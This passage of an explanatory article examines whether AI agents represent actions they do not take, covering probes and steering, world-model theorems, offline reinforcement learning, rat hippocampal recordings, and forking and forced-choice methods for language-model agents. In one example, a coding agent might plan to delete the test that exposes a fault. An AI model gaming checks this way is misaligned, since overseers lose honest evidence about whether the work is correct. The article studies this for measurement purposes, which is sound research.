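# How AI Agents Represent Actions They Do Not Take

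## What it means for an agent to represent an action it does not take

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and puts out actions, in an environment that its actions can change. Chess programs are agents, and so are language models that browse websites or write and run code. At each step the agent takes one action, usually out of several that would have worked. It may or may not hold an internal record that the others were available, where they would have led, and how good they were. Watching what the system does usually isn't enough to tell whether it holds such a record. Decision theorists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers have worked on versions of this question. It also matters in practice because people ask AI systems what they could have done or what they are able to do, and would like to know whether anything inside the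 system supports the answer.

### The junction

An agent walks up a corridor to a T-junction and goes left. It may have weighed both corridors and preferred the left one. It may have gone left on its last two hundred visits and repeated itself. Or it may follow a local rule, such as turning toward the brighter side, without considering either corridor. An observer sees the same left turn in every case. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) opens with nearly the same scene to set out the problem for language models.

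The environment is everything outside the agent, which here means the maze, the food in it, and the interface that accepts the commands "left" and "right". The policy maps the agent's observations to an action, or to a probability for each action. In the systems discussed here, the policy is nearly always a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose settings come from training. Activations are the intermediate vectors of numbers that the network computes as it processes a particular input. Anything the network represents about the right-hand corridor during this decision must be in its activations.

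Researchers look for a representation by training a probe, a second and much smaller model, to read one stated property off the activations. A researcher might record the activations at several thousand junctions, note whether the right-hand corridor held food at each, fit the probe on most of these records and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on these held-out records, the activations carry information about the food. Because the probe does not alter the network, its success does not show whether the network uses that information.

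To test whether an agent's choice depends on something inside its network, researchers intervene on the network. In steering, a common method, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations while the network runs and watches whether the action changes. The vector might be the average difference between activations with food on the right and activations with food on the left. In patching, the researcher saves activations from one run and pastes them into another. If an agent facing food on the left turns right after receiving activations from a run with food on the right, the pasted activations contained something that its choice depends on.

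### Four things to know about the other corridor

Every morning a keeper puts one piece of food at the end of one corridor, the left one on 70% of days and the right one on 30%. The food is worth 10 points to the agent, and the walk subtracts 1. At the junction, the agent's policy gives "left" a probability of 0.95.

| What the agent might represent | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the command is open (1 = yes) | 1 | 1 |
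| Chance of finding food after taking it | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Value in points | 2 | 6 |
| Chance that the agent takes it | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The second row holds action-conditional predictions, which describe what happens next if the agent takes a stated action. These predictions give the values 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 for the right-hand corridor and 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 for the left. The last row describes the agent's behaviour, which the rows above do not determine. An agent that always took the better corridor would have 0 under "right", and one that sometimes explored might have 0.3.

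An agent can have any one of these without the others. For example, a new agent placed in the maze with only a list of legal commands has only what the first row describes. The list includes "right", but with no outcome or value attached, and the agent is not yet inclined toward or against it.

A network that has learned from video of the maze might have only what the second row describes. It could predict that three in ten right turns lead to food without representing whether a gate blocks that corridor today, whether food is worth having, or which way any particular agent tends to go.

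An agent can also store an action's value without representing what the action leads to. Suppose it has averaged the points it earned after past right turns and stored the result, 2, as the value of "right". That number doesn't describe the food or the corridor. If the keeper stopped putting food on that side, the stored value would stay at 2 until the agent had turned right a few more times.

An agent that runs purely on habit may compute the probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 directly from the sight of the junction, without estimating anything else. Any policy that outputs action probabilities produces such numbers, so finding the 0.05 inside the network is little evidence that the agent knows where the corridor leads.

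### What "could" refers to

The first row raises the question of in what sense the agent could have gone right if it was always going to go left. A neural network computes the same numbers whenever it gets the same input, so an agent that always takes its most probable action will go left every time it reaches this junction with these observations. The question remains even if the agent chooses randomly. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2020) writes an agent's action as a = A(m, ω), where m is the agent's memory state and ω is the random seed. Once both are fixed, only one action is possible.

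Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, starts his answer with early planning programs. Such a program receives a start state, a goal state and a set of actions that turn one state into another. It labels a state "reachable" when it finds a way to get there from the start. Any state that can be reached from a reachable state also gets the label, so if turning right leads into the corridor and the corridor leads to the food, the food is reachable. The actions themselves are labeled reachable without any search, because the search can't proceed without them.

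On this account, "could" is that label. To choose, the procedure supposes that its own output is "left" and works out what would follow, does the same for "right", and returns the option with the better result. One of the two suppositions is false, but the procedure cannot determine which until it has finished. It can choose in this way even though it is deterministic. In the comments under the post, Yudkowsky says that choosing does not require it to be physically possible to have chosen differently.

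This seems right for agents that search, but it leaves open whether a given agent searches. *Possibility and Could-ness* also claims that nobody can write a decision algorithm that directly outputs the only action it can output, but a lookup table with the entry "junction: left" does this. If the table doesn't count as a decision algorithm, the claim is true by definition and doesn't help with an agent whose internals are unknown.

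Scott Aaronson raised a related worry in the comments that a person's internal procedures may never list many of the things the person could do. The list can also include actions that are impossible, since a programmer can build a chooser around any made-up set of options and payoffs. An agent in a maze might carefully compare "left" with "right" when the right-hand gate is shut, and overlook "back", which it could have taken.

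"The agent could have gone right" has several meanings, and anyone testing the claim has to specify which one they mean. It may mean that the environment would have accepted the command and carried it out. In that case "right" was an available action, and it became an unchosen one when the agent went left. It may also mean that the agent could have succeeded by going right. If the right-hand corridor crosses a narrow ledge from which this agent falls nine times in ten, "right" is still available, but the agent would rarely reach the food. Or it may mean that the agent considered going right, which is a fact about its processing on this occasion and can be true or false whatever the maze and the ledge are like.

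"Could" can also mean "with some probability". Yudkowsky contrasts being able to have a heart attack at any time with being able to have one whenever one wants. At the junction, the probability sense belongs to the bottom row of the table. If training reduced the 0.05 to zero, "right" would still be as available to the agent as before.

### Before the turn and after it

Suppose the agent goes left and finds the food. Before the turn, the correct prediction for "right" was a 0.3 chance of food and a value of 2. The maze only ever holds one piece, so it is now certain that the right-hand corridor was empty, and going there would have earned −1. Had the left corridor been empty instead, the food must have been on the right and the answer would be 9. (Weighted by how often each case comes up, 0.7 × −1 + 0.3 × 9 gives back the original 2.)

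The prediction and the later judgement concern the same unchosen action, but they are different quantities, and the agent can compute only the prediction when it chooses. A probe trained to find the 9 or the −1 in activations from before the turn will therefore fail, but this will not show that the agent didn't represent the unchosen action.

Déletang and colleagues set out the usual formal version of this, which has three kinds of query. An association, P(food | right), is the probability of food given that the agent was seen to turn right. If a trainer used to nudge the agent right on days when the food was there, food might follow 90% of the right turns in the logs. An intervention, P(food | do(right)), is the probability of food when someone sends the agent right whether or not the food is there, say 30%. An agent choosing without the trainer's help needs the second probability. A counterfactual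 is about what would have happened if the agent had turned right, given that it actually turned left and found food.

The agent could answer all of these questions for itself. Researchers also create counterfactuals by changing the situation and running the agent again, and it is easy to credit the agent with a supposition that only the researcher made. In an example from the same report by Déletang and colleagues, two agents had to collect a reward pill at the end of one arm of a T-maze. In agent A's training, each type of floor (grass or sand) was always paired with the same pill location, while agent B trained on every combination. In mazes with the usual pairing, the two were impossible to tell apart. When the pill was on the left, each went left with probability 0.996.

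Then the researchers moved the pill independently of the floor. Agent B still went to a pill on the left with probability 0.996, but agent A dropped to 0.536, close to chance. When they set the floor by hand, agent A's choice followed the floor almost perfectly, while agent B's probability stayed around 0.5. So agent A had learned a local rule about floors, and watching it in ordinary mazes could not have revealed this.

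That is strong evidence about what each choice depends on, but it doesn't show that agent B supposed anything about the arm it didn't enter. A rule like "go where the pill is" would produce the same 0.996 without representing the empty arm. Changing the maze can distinguish an agent that follows the floor from one that follows the food, but finding out whether either one represents the other branch (the course of events that the unchosen action would have started) requires examining the agent's internals.

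### Rats at a choice point

The rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains neurons called place cells that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. If neuroscientists record enough of these cells at once, they can work out the rat's location from the firing alone, much as a researcher can use a probe to read information from a network's activations.

*Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal* (Johnson and Redish, 2007) reports recordings from the hippocampal region CA3 in rats running T-shaped decision tasks. *On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008) describes one of the mazes as a single T where a tone on the central stem signalled which arm would be rewarded. As the rats made their decision, the location decoded from the recorded activity swept forward from the animal down one path and then the other, and it was ahead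 of the rat more than behind it. A later review, *The hippocampus and exploration*, adds that the out-of-place firing was coordinated across the recorded cells and gave coherent positions moving toward the feeders, which makes it hard to dismiss as noise.

The sweeps accompany a visible behaviour in which rats pause at a choice point and look back and forth. At other times, rats run on as though they had already decided. Psychologists in the 1930s named the pausing "vicarious trial and error", and *Vicarious trial and error* (Redish, 2016) links the alternating representations to it. According to *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues, 2016), the sweeps appear early in learning and disappear shortly after, as deliberate choice gives way to habit. The junction problem therefore arises in animals too, since a rat may make the same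 turn on two different days through different mental processes.

Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found activity constantly switching between representations of two upcoming maze paths, eight times a second. *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences* extends the observation to rats in an open field, away from any fixed decision point. The review *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* interprets such firing as representing possibilities in general, not only planned futures. If the hippocampus represents alternatives all the time, then observing this at a junction is weaker evidence that the rat is deliberating there.

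It is even less clear whether the activity steers the choice. The switching grew stronger as the rats neared the decision point but did not appear to control directly which path they took, according to *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, a Neuroscience News report on the work of Kay and colleagues. *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* describes an experiment in which inhibiting hippocampal activity before rats set off caused errors in where they went, but only in rats trained to navigate by the layout of their surroundings, not in those trained to navigate relative to their own bodies. The hippocampus therefore matters to some choices, but inhibiting it also suppresses whatever it represents about the chosen goal, so the experiment can't show that representing the unchosen paths in particular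 made a difference.

### Present, computed, used

Someone who says that an agent "represents" its unchosen actions may mean one or more of three things, namely that information about those actions is present in the agent before it acts, that the agent computed this information during the current decision, and that the information influenced the choice. Sion separates much the same three claims for language models. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true of an agent's information about the right-hand corridor while another is false.

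A probe that reads the 0.3 from the activations supports the claim that the figure is present there. But the agent may have copied the figure from a sign at the junction, or retrieved it from memory of earlier visits. To argue that the agent worked it out on the spot, a researcher would need further evidence, such as the figure building up over successive stages of processing when the agent must combine several facts to get it, but not when the sign states it.

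An action the agent doesn't take can also influence its choice without the agent recomputing that action's value. For example, an agent can choose the left corridor by comparing stored values of 2 and 6. The value of the other corridor affects this choice even if the agent hasn't explored or simulated that corridor since last week.

To test whether a represented value influences an agent's choice, a researcher can change the value and check whether the action changes as predicted. Suppose the researcher finds the part of the activations that encodes the value of "right" and raises it from 2 to 8, leaving "left" at 6. An agent that chooses by comparing the two values should now turn right, but one that computes both and then acts from habit will still go left, even though the probe read the original 2 correctly in both agents.

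## Whether choosing well requires a model of the other actions

An agent that turns left out of habit gets as much reward as one that compares the left and right corridors, as long as left remains the better choice. Good performance therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will find any information about the right-hand corridor. A tester's expectations should depend a good deal on the agent's design and the range of goals it can achieve.

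### What different designs have to store

The simplest design is a policy network that outputs only action probabilities. For the maze, it needs only 0.95 and 0.05. Developers often add a second output for training, which estimates how many points the agent will earn from its current position. In the maze, this estimate would be 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 2 = 5.8, an average over both corridors that doesn't show how many points the right-hand one is worth.

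A Q-function stores a value for each action in each state, here 6 for "left" and 2 for "right", but not what the action leads to. A successor representation stores the expected number of visits to each future state after an action. For "right", it stores 0.3 visits to food and 0.7 visits to an empty corridor end. The agent calculates the action's value by multiplying each number by the value of that place and adding the results. An explicit planner has a rule that predicts the next state from a state and an action, and it applies this rule to candidate actions when choosing.

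On ordinary mornings all of these agents turn left. Now suppose the food goes bad, so that eating it loses the agent 10 points, and the agent learns this outside the maze. The value of "left" drops to 0.7 × (−10) − 1 = −8, and the value of "right" drops to 0.3 × (−10) − 1 = −4.

| Design | What it stores about "right" | Next turn after the food goes bad |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Probability 0.05 | Left, until further training |
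| Q-function | Value 2 | Left, until bad meals lower the stored 6 |
| Successor representation | 0.3 visits to food, 0.7 to an empty end | Right |
| Explicit planner | A rule that predicts what follows a right turn | Right |

To distinguish the last two, the keeper can keep the food the same and swap the odds, so that the food lies on the right on 70% of days. A planner that receives the new odds can use them immediately, but the successor representation still holds the old visit counts. Those counts also assume that the agent behaves as usual after the turn. If there is a second junction beyond the right-hand corridor, and the agent habitually turns away from a large reward there, the entry for "right" leaves that reward out.

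A network that learns from recordings of behaviour may hold other quantities that are easy to confuse with these. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes policies and world models as different conditional predictions from one joint distribution over actions and future observations. A policy predicts the action from the situation, a forward model predicts the outcome from the action, and an inverse model predicts the action from the outcome. In the corridor example, the policy gives "right" a probability of 0.05, the forward model gives food a probability of 0.3 after "right", and the inverse model gives "right" a probability of (0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.7) ≈ 0.02 when the outcome is food. Only the 0.3 describes where the corridor leads, so a tester has to decide in advance which number the probe should recover.

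The name of a design does not show what a trained network computes. "Model-free" means the training method does not build or consult a model of the environment, yet researchers have found evidence of planning inside a model-free network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### When a ranking is enough

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) works out mathematically when an agent can do without an internal model. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which one it is in. For each state and action, there is a fixed probability of moving to each possible next state. A world model here is a set of estimates of all these probabilities, including those for actions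 the agent never takes. The agent receives a goal and responds to each situation with one definite action.

The second theorem covers agents whose goals concern only the next state. If an agent at the junction has a 0.7 probability of finding food one step to the left and a 0.3 probability of finding it one step to the right, an agent that has stored "for food, go left" is already optimal. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.02 and 0.01.

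The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities of those effects. An observer who sees only optimal choices therefore can't rule out any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability. The choices do show that left is at least as good as right, but not how likely each action's outcomes are. An agent with only immediate goals might still have a full world model, but it doesn't need one to succeed.

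An agent that maximizes one fixed reward over a long time needs much less than a full model of its environment. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), learning which policy is optimal gives an observer n log m bits about an environment with n states and m actions, provided almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, which is just enough to record the best action in each state. A full model would have to specify the environment's 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent transition probabilities.

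### How a range of goals brings out the probabilities

The first theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns agents that can achieve many different multi-step goals. An observer finds out what such an agent has learned by giving it either-or goals and watching which alternative it chooses.

In the original maze, where food is on the right on 30% of days, the observer asks for ten trips down the right-hand corridor and offers the agent two bets. The agent's first command only records which bet it takes. If the command is "right", the agent succeeds if food turns up on at most k of the ten trips, and if it is "left", the agent succeeds if food turns up on more than k.

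For k = 2, the chance of at most two finds is 38% and the chance of more than two is 62%, so a good agent first chooses "left". For k = 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it first chooses "right". The observer raises k from 0 and sees the agent switch at 3, which gives 3 out of 10, or 0.3, as the probability of food on the right. The observer needs only the agent's choices to find this probability, even if the agent has no ordinary reason to go right.

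Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows a failure rate δ. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.04, the agent has to choose correctly in both of the examples above. With δ = 0.4, it may take the worse bet at k = 2, because 0.38 is more than 0.6 × 0.62, and the observer's estimate could then fall to 0.2.

The other quantity in the theorem is the goal depth n, the number of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order. Each trip uses two of them and the opening command uses one, so ten trips make a goal of depth 21. For an agent with failure rate δ on goals up to depth n, the error in the extracted probability is at most

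√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With no failures at all, this equals the standard error that a statistician would get by estimating P from (n − 1)/2 actual trials. Take P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04. At depth 50 the bound is √(0.5 / 47.04), about 0.10, and at depth 5,000 it is about 0.01. A hundred times the depth buys one more decimal place. (For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues also show that the error shrinks faster than this.)

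The guarantee is weak for rare outcomes. If P = 0.01, the bound at depth 50 is about 0.02, which is twice the probability. An agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred fall from a ledge as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. This matters because when an agent has avoided an action, the outcomes people most want to ask about are often rare.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount, and extracted a model from the agents' choices alone. At a goal depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Increasing the depth to 600 lowered these errors only to 0.155 and 0.031, because deeper goals can't reveal knowledge that the agent never acquired.

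Every agent also failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, and the extraction still worked on average. But these agents were planners with an explicit learned model, so the experiment confirms that the procedure recovers a model when one exists, without testing whether a model-free network would have one.

### From many choices to a single one

The observer needs a series of choices, each under a different goal, to infer the 0.3. An agent could make these choices using an enormous table that lists the right opening command for every possible bet. This agent would satisfy the theorem, and the observer could infer the same 0.3 from its choices. Yet on any given morning the agent would look up a single entry and would not use the 0.3 to choose its command.

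*General agents need world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that the policy encodes a world model, but says explicitly that the proof doesn't establish that the agent uses it, for planning or otherwise. The conference proceedings list the paper under that title, but "contain" is a safer verb than "need" because the proof shows only that the model is present.

They add that the model must also be in the network's activations, since the activations determine the policy. This holds for the activations under all goals taken together. Under one goal on one morning, the activations need only contain enough to produce that morning's action. Failing to find the right-hand corridor's odds in activations recorded under a single goal therefore does not contradict the theorem. Recording activations at the same junction under many goals would be a fairer test.

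The assumption of broad competence has drawn criticism. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, consider agents that choose from the current state and the goal alone, without memory. They prove that unless such an agent is optimal, it can't keep to one failure rate below 1 on goals of unlimited depth, because some deep goal will always defeat it. This doesn't refute Richens and colleagues, whose guarantee stops at a stated depth and whose proof uses only a small set of goals. It does suggest that few real agents are competent everywhere, and Lu and colleagues therefore give a separate guarantee for each transition. If the agent's failure rate is below one half on goals that isolate one transition, the error for that transition is at most

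( 1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P) ) / (1 − 2δ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and n = 50, this gives about 0.02, a clear improvement on 0.10. But the part containing δ doesn't shrink with depth, and at n = 5,000 the result is 0.011, slightly worse than the older bound.

To decide which transitions qualify, the procedure compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so the tester must already know this probability or have a good estimate of it. The comparison also removes transitions that the agent gets wrong, so errors are naturally smaller on the ones that remain.

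A demonstration in a 625-state maze shows how uneven an agent's knowledge can be. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay at qualifying transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when the researchers placed a pen and paper at transitions that did not qualify. Lu and colleagues also prove that where an agent does badly, someone can construct a false environment in which the same choices would have been good. From behaviour alone, an observer can't tell whether the agent has a wrong model of that region or plans badly with a right one. Probes might be able to, which is a good reason to examine the agent's internals.

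The original proof also requires the agent to see the full state and never to randomize. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements. An agent that randomizes must have a failure rate below one half, since otherwise it could toss a coin between the two bets every time and reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser. For example, at depth 51, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, it is 0.18 instead of 0.10.

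Under the extension to partial observability, the theorem holds even if all states look identical to the agent. With no time limit, the agent can wander at random and will eventually complete its ten trips. Only the opening bet requires knowledge. Cifuentes points out that the agent may then achieve its goal without knowing that it has, and that the result might fail if slowness were penalized. He also notes that an agent whose goals concern only its own observations need not know the world behind them. Many practical agents are closer to this last case, so the extension is less useful to a tester than its title suggests.

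### Why knowledge of untaken actions is often poor

Ordinary training gives an agent feedback on the action it took. Over 1,000 mornings, an agent that goes right with probability 0.05 sees about 50 outcomes on the right and 950 on the left. If it uses these outcomes to estimate the chance of food in each corridor, the standard error is about 0.065 for the right and 0.015 for the left. If training then lowers the 0.05 to 0.001, the agent will see the right-hand corridor about once in the next 1,000 mornings, so further training will do little to correct any mistaken belief about it.

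The problem is worse in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from recordings. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by adding the reward to the value of the best action in the next state. If an action never appears in the recordings, the network's estimate of its value is a guess, and choosing the action with the highest estimate favors guesses that are too high. Suppose a junction has ten corridors that nobody in the recordings entered, each worth 2, and the errors in the network's estimates are independent with a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will be about 5 on average, and training passes this inflated value back to the actions that lead to the junction. An agent that could act in the maze would enter the corridor, receive 2 and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't.

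In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) trained one agent by having it act, while training a second with the same algorithm on the first agent's data. The second did much worse. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) proposed a widely used remedy, which lowers the estimated values of actions that the recorded data don't support. After such training, a probe may find a low value for an unchosen action because the method lowered it, regardless of what the action would have led to.

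Explicit planners have the same problem if they learn their model from their own play. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns to predict rewards, values and its own likely moves, and searches ahead with these predictions without learning to reproduce the board or screen. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well its model evaluates different policies, or ways of playing. The model was poor at evaluating policies that were not used in training, which limited how far planning could improve on what the program already did. The search also favours moves that MuZero's policy makes likely, which keeps it mostly where the model is accurate. So MuZero can play very well even if its predictions are poor for moves it would never consider, and a tester who asks about those moves is testing the weakest part of the model.

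*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes another way that models trained to continue recorded sequences, such as language models, can go wrong. For example, a model might be trained on recordings of an expert who can see the food and always walks to it. The expert goes right on 30% of days and finds food every time, so the model learns, correctly, that food always follows a right turn in the recordings. If the model then controls an agent that can't see the food and outputs "right", it predicts food with certainty, although the true chance is 30%. It has treated its own action as evidence about where the food is, as if the expert had chosen it.

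If a tester asks this model about the other corridor, it will also predict food there with certainty. A probe that recovers both predictions will have found action-conditional predictions, but they are useless for choosing because they are the same. In the terms of Déletang and colleagues, the model has learned P(food | right) but needs P(food | do(right)). Ortega and colleagues show that treating actions as interventions removes the error. A model that acts and learns from the results will also learn that turning right often leads to no food, but again only for the turns it takes.

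### What knowing about alternatives adds to learning

Even a model-free method can produce knowledge of untaken actions if rewards depend on that knowledge. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a small recurrent network on thousands of causal puzzles. Each puzzle had five variables, one of them hidden, and some variables raised or lowered others. The network had four steps to gather information and then had to pick the variable with the highest value after an outside change. In one version, the network first learned about the puzzle by setting variables itself. On the final step, it had to pick the variable that would have had the highest value if someone had made a different change on the step before.

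To answer correctly, the network has to infer what chance contributed on that step, hold it fixed, and change only the intervention. Dasgupta and colleagues report that the trained agent made such counterfactual predictions when tested on 408 causal graphs it had not seen in training. They froze its weights before testing, so it had to learn the structure of each graph in its activations. The result shows that a network can learn to represent what would have followed from another action. But the training rewarded exactly this skill, so the result gives little reason to expect it in an agent that was not rewarded for it.

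Knowledge of alternatives can also help an agent learn faster by separating the effect of an action from luck. Suppose rain floods the maze on half of all mornings and takes away 20 points whichever way the agent goes. Leaving aside luck with the food, going left earns 6 points on dry mornings and −14 on wet ones, an average of −4. Many training methods subtract such an average, called a baseline, from what the agent earned, and make the action more likely if the result is positive. Left then scores +10 on dry mornings and −10 on wet ones, so the agent needs many mornings to average out the weather. If the baseline is instead what going right would have earned on the same morning (2 when dry, −18 when wet), left scores +4 every time.

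*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this idea. The method uses a counterfactual world model, which takes what happened and predicts how it would have differed under another action. The model doesn't have to forecast the rain because the rain is already in the record. Its training data can be pairs of runs that share the same random events but differ in the action. Where no such pairs exist, the method trains an ordinary generative model, infers the random input behind the observed outcome, and generates again from that input with a different action.

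Kim and colleagues report that when the effects of actions are more predictable than the environment, these models are easier to learn than ordinary ones and lead to better policies. If the learner picks its model from a million candidates, one of their proofs guarantees the advantage at the first step once random events move the next state about 53 times as far as the choice of action does. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the advantage may appear at much smaller ratios.

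The comparison can also add noise. In the original maze, where one corridor always earns 9 and the other always earns −1, the difference is either +10 or −10, whereas subtracting the ordinary baseline of 5.8 gives +3.2 or −6.8. Counterfactual baselines help when luck affects both branches in the same direction, as the rain does. Kim and colleagues prove that they reduce noise only under stated conditions.

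A counterfactual world model of this kind is used during training, after the outcome is known. The trained policy may store nothing beyond the numbers 0.95 and 0.05. So if developers trained an agent with counterfactual comparisons, something represented the untaken actions during training, but a tester still has to check whether the finished agent represents them.

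## Establishing which actions were open to the agent

To test whether an agent represents the actions it didn't choose, a tester needs a list of those actions that doesn't come from the agent. In a grid world with four moves this is easy, because the tester can try each move from the current square and see which ones a wall blocks. A language model that controls a computer can write any command, so the tester first has to decide what counts as one action.

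### The size of an action

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token strings, many of which a computer terminal would run. Each token can be treated as an action, but many token choices change only the wording. For example, the commands "ls" and "ls ." differ by one token but list the same files.

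The next level up is the tool call, a complete command that the scaffold (the software around the model) carries out, such as reading a file or running the tests. The level above that is the whole plan. A coding agent might plan to repair a faulty function or to delete the test that exposes the fault, and both plans could begin by reading the same files.

Actions should be defined at the level of detail the question requires. To find out whether the agent represented the option of deleting the test, the tester should group every command that would delete it and count the group as one action. Looking at the agent's second most probable token doesn't help, because it may be a synonym for the most probable one.

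*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) uses groups of this kind for agents that call tools or ask users questions. At each decision point, the procedure saves the state of the environment and makes a copy for every legal category of action. In each copy, it restricts the agent to that category for one turn, then lets it finish the task freely. The 1,036 decision points yielded 3,115 outcomes, about three each, and the procedure recorded success, cost and critical errors. The weakness is that one category can include both a useful search and a hopeless one, and the record contains only the search the agent wrote.

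### Trying the action out

The direct way to check whether an action was available is to restore the saved state and submit the action. This works only if the restored copy behaves like the original. For software agents, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) state in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* that any fixed sequence of actions must give the same distribution of results from the copy as from the original state. They kept only training tasks that passed a filter of three reruns. Without such a check, a command might fail because the copy had lost a network connection, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the action had been unavailable.

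Finding out what an action leads to takes more than one run. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) points out that two branches can differ because they start with different actions, or because the same action can have different outcomes by chance. A single right turn that ends at food is weak evidence of where right turns generally lead. The agent's later choices also add variation. To limit this, *Davinci-Tool* (2026) samples alternatives at random at the fork and has the agent take its most probable output from then on.

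The number of runs also has to stay manageable. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) notes that trying K actions at each of T turns takes K^T runs, or about 3.5 billion for 3 actions and 20 turns. *Davinci-Tool* forks only along the original run. With three candidates at each of ten decisions, that takes 21 runs, including the original.

### The probability of each listed action

After listing the actions, the tester can work out how likely the agent was to take each one. A game-playing policy outputs these probabilities directly. For a language model, the tester places the text of the action after everything the agent has seen, reads the probability of each token given the ones before it, and multiplies them together. Li and colleagues compute the probability of a tool call this way.

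Suppose the agent at the junction begins its command with "turn" with probability 0.9 or "go" with probability 0.1. It then writes "right" with probability 0.04 after "turn" and 0.14 after "go". "Turn right" therefore has a probability of 0.036 and "go right" 0.014, so the action they share has a probability of 0.05. A tester who scored only "go right" would have estimated less than a third of the action's probability. Length also distorts the comparison. If every token of a 40-token command has a probability of 0.95, the whole command has a probability of only 0.13, even if the agent was almost sure to issue it in some wording.

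The measurement is also hard to interpret for agents that reason in text before acting. If the reasoning ends with "so I'll turn left", the probability of "left" will be close to 1, even if the agent turns right in half of its other runs. The tester has to look earlier in the reasoning, before the agent states its choice.

### Forcing a choice partway through

Forced choice interrupts a model's reasoning and makes the model answer immediately. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), which credits the idea to Lanham and colleagues (2023), cuts the text after a given step. It then adds a marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, which the model completes. Repeating this after every step shows how the answer develops.

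Sampling an answer isn't necessary if the options are few. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, read the network's raw scores for the four options of a multiple-choice question and convert them to probabilities with the softmax formula,

p(i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the score of option i. At the junction, scores of 3 for "left" and 1 for "right" would give 0.88 and 0.12. With two large reasoning models, forced answers to recall-type exam questions usually matched the final answer from the start of the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions the match started much lower and improved gradually, so the method can pick up both early and late decisions.

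*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measures forced-choice probabilities over the agent's possible actions at each point where its text is cut off. It defines the commitment point as the earliest cut after which the preferred action stays the same. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) has the agent write out a complete action from each cut-off text. This doesn't require a list of possible actions, but it gives only one action per cut, while forced choice gives a probability for every action on the list.

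The softmax step can hide the fact that the list omits what the model would probably have written. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.0008 and "right" 0.0002, it would almost certainly have written something else, but the formula still returns 0.8 and 0.2. Testers should report the total original probability of the listed options.

Forced choice also measures what the agent would do if it had to choose immediately, which may differ from what it would do if it continued. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), answers forced before any reasoning matched the model's usual answer on 67% of test questions, and on 56% of those from early 2026. The mismatches aren't necessarily errors of the method, since reasoning is supposed to change some answers.

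The agent may also just copy from the cut-off text. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that a model given completed reasoning tends to copy the stated answer without retracing the steps. If the text before the cut includes "the right-hand side looks better", a forced choice of "right" may reflect only that statement.

Forcing an answer can also make a decision appear to come later than it did. *Thought Anchors* (2025) forced an answer 100 times at each sentence and found the largest shifts at sentences that carry out calculations, but warns that earlier sentences may already have determined those calculations. If the agent writes "I'll check the keeper's notice first" and four sentences later reads that today's food is on the right, the forced choice changes at the later sentence, although the decision to check had already practically settled the right turn. The tester can see this only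 by letting the agent continue from the earlier sentence.

### Forking Paths Analysis

Resampling shows which actions were open to the agent. The tester keeps the text up to some point, has the model continue it many times, and counts how many runs reach each outcome. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) applies this method at every token of an answer.

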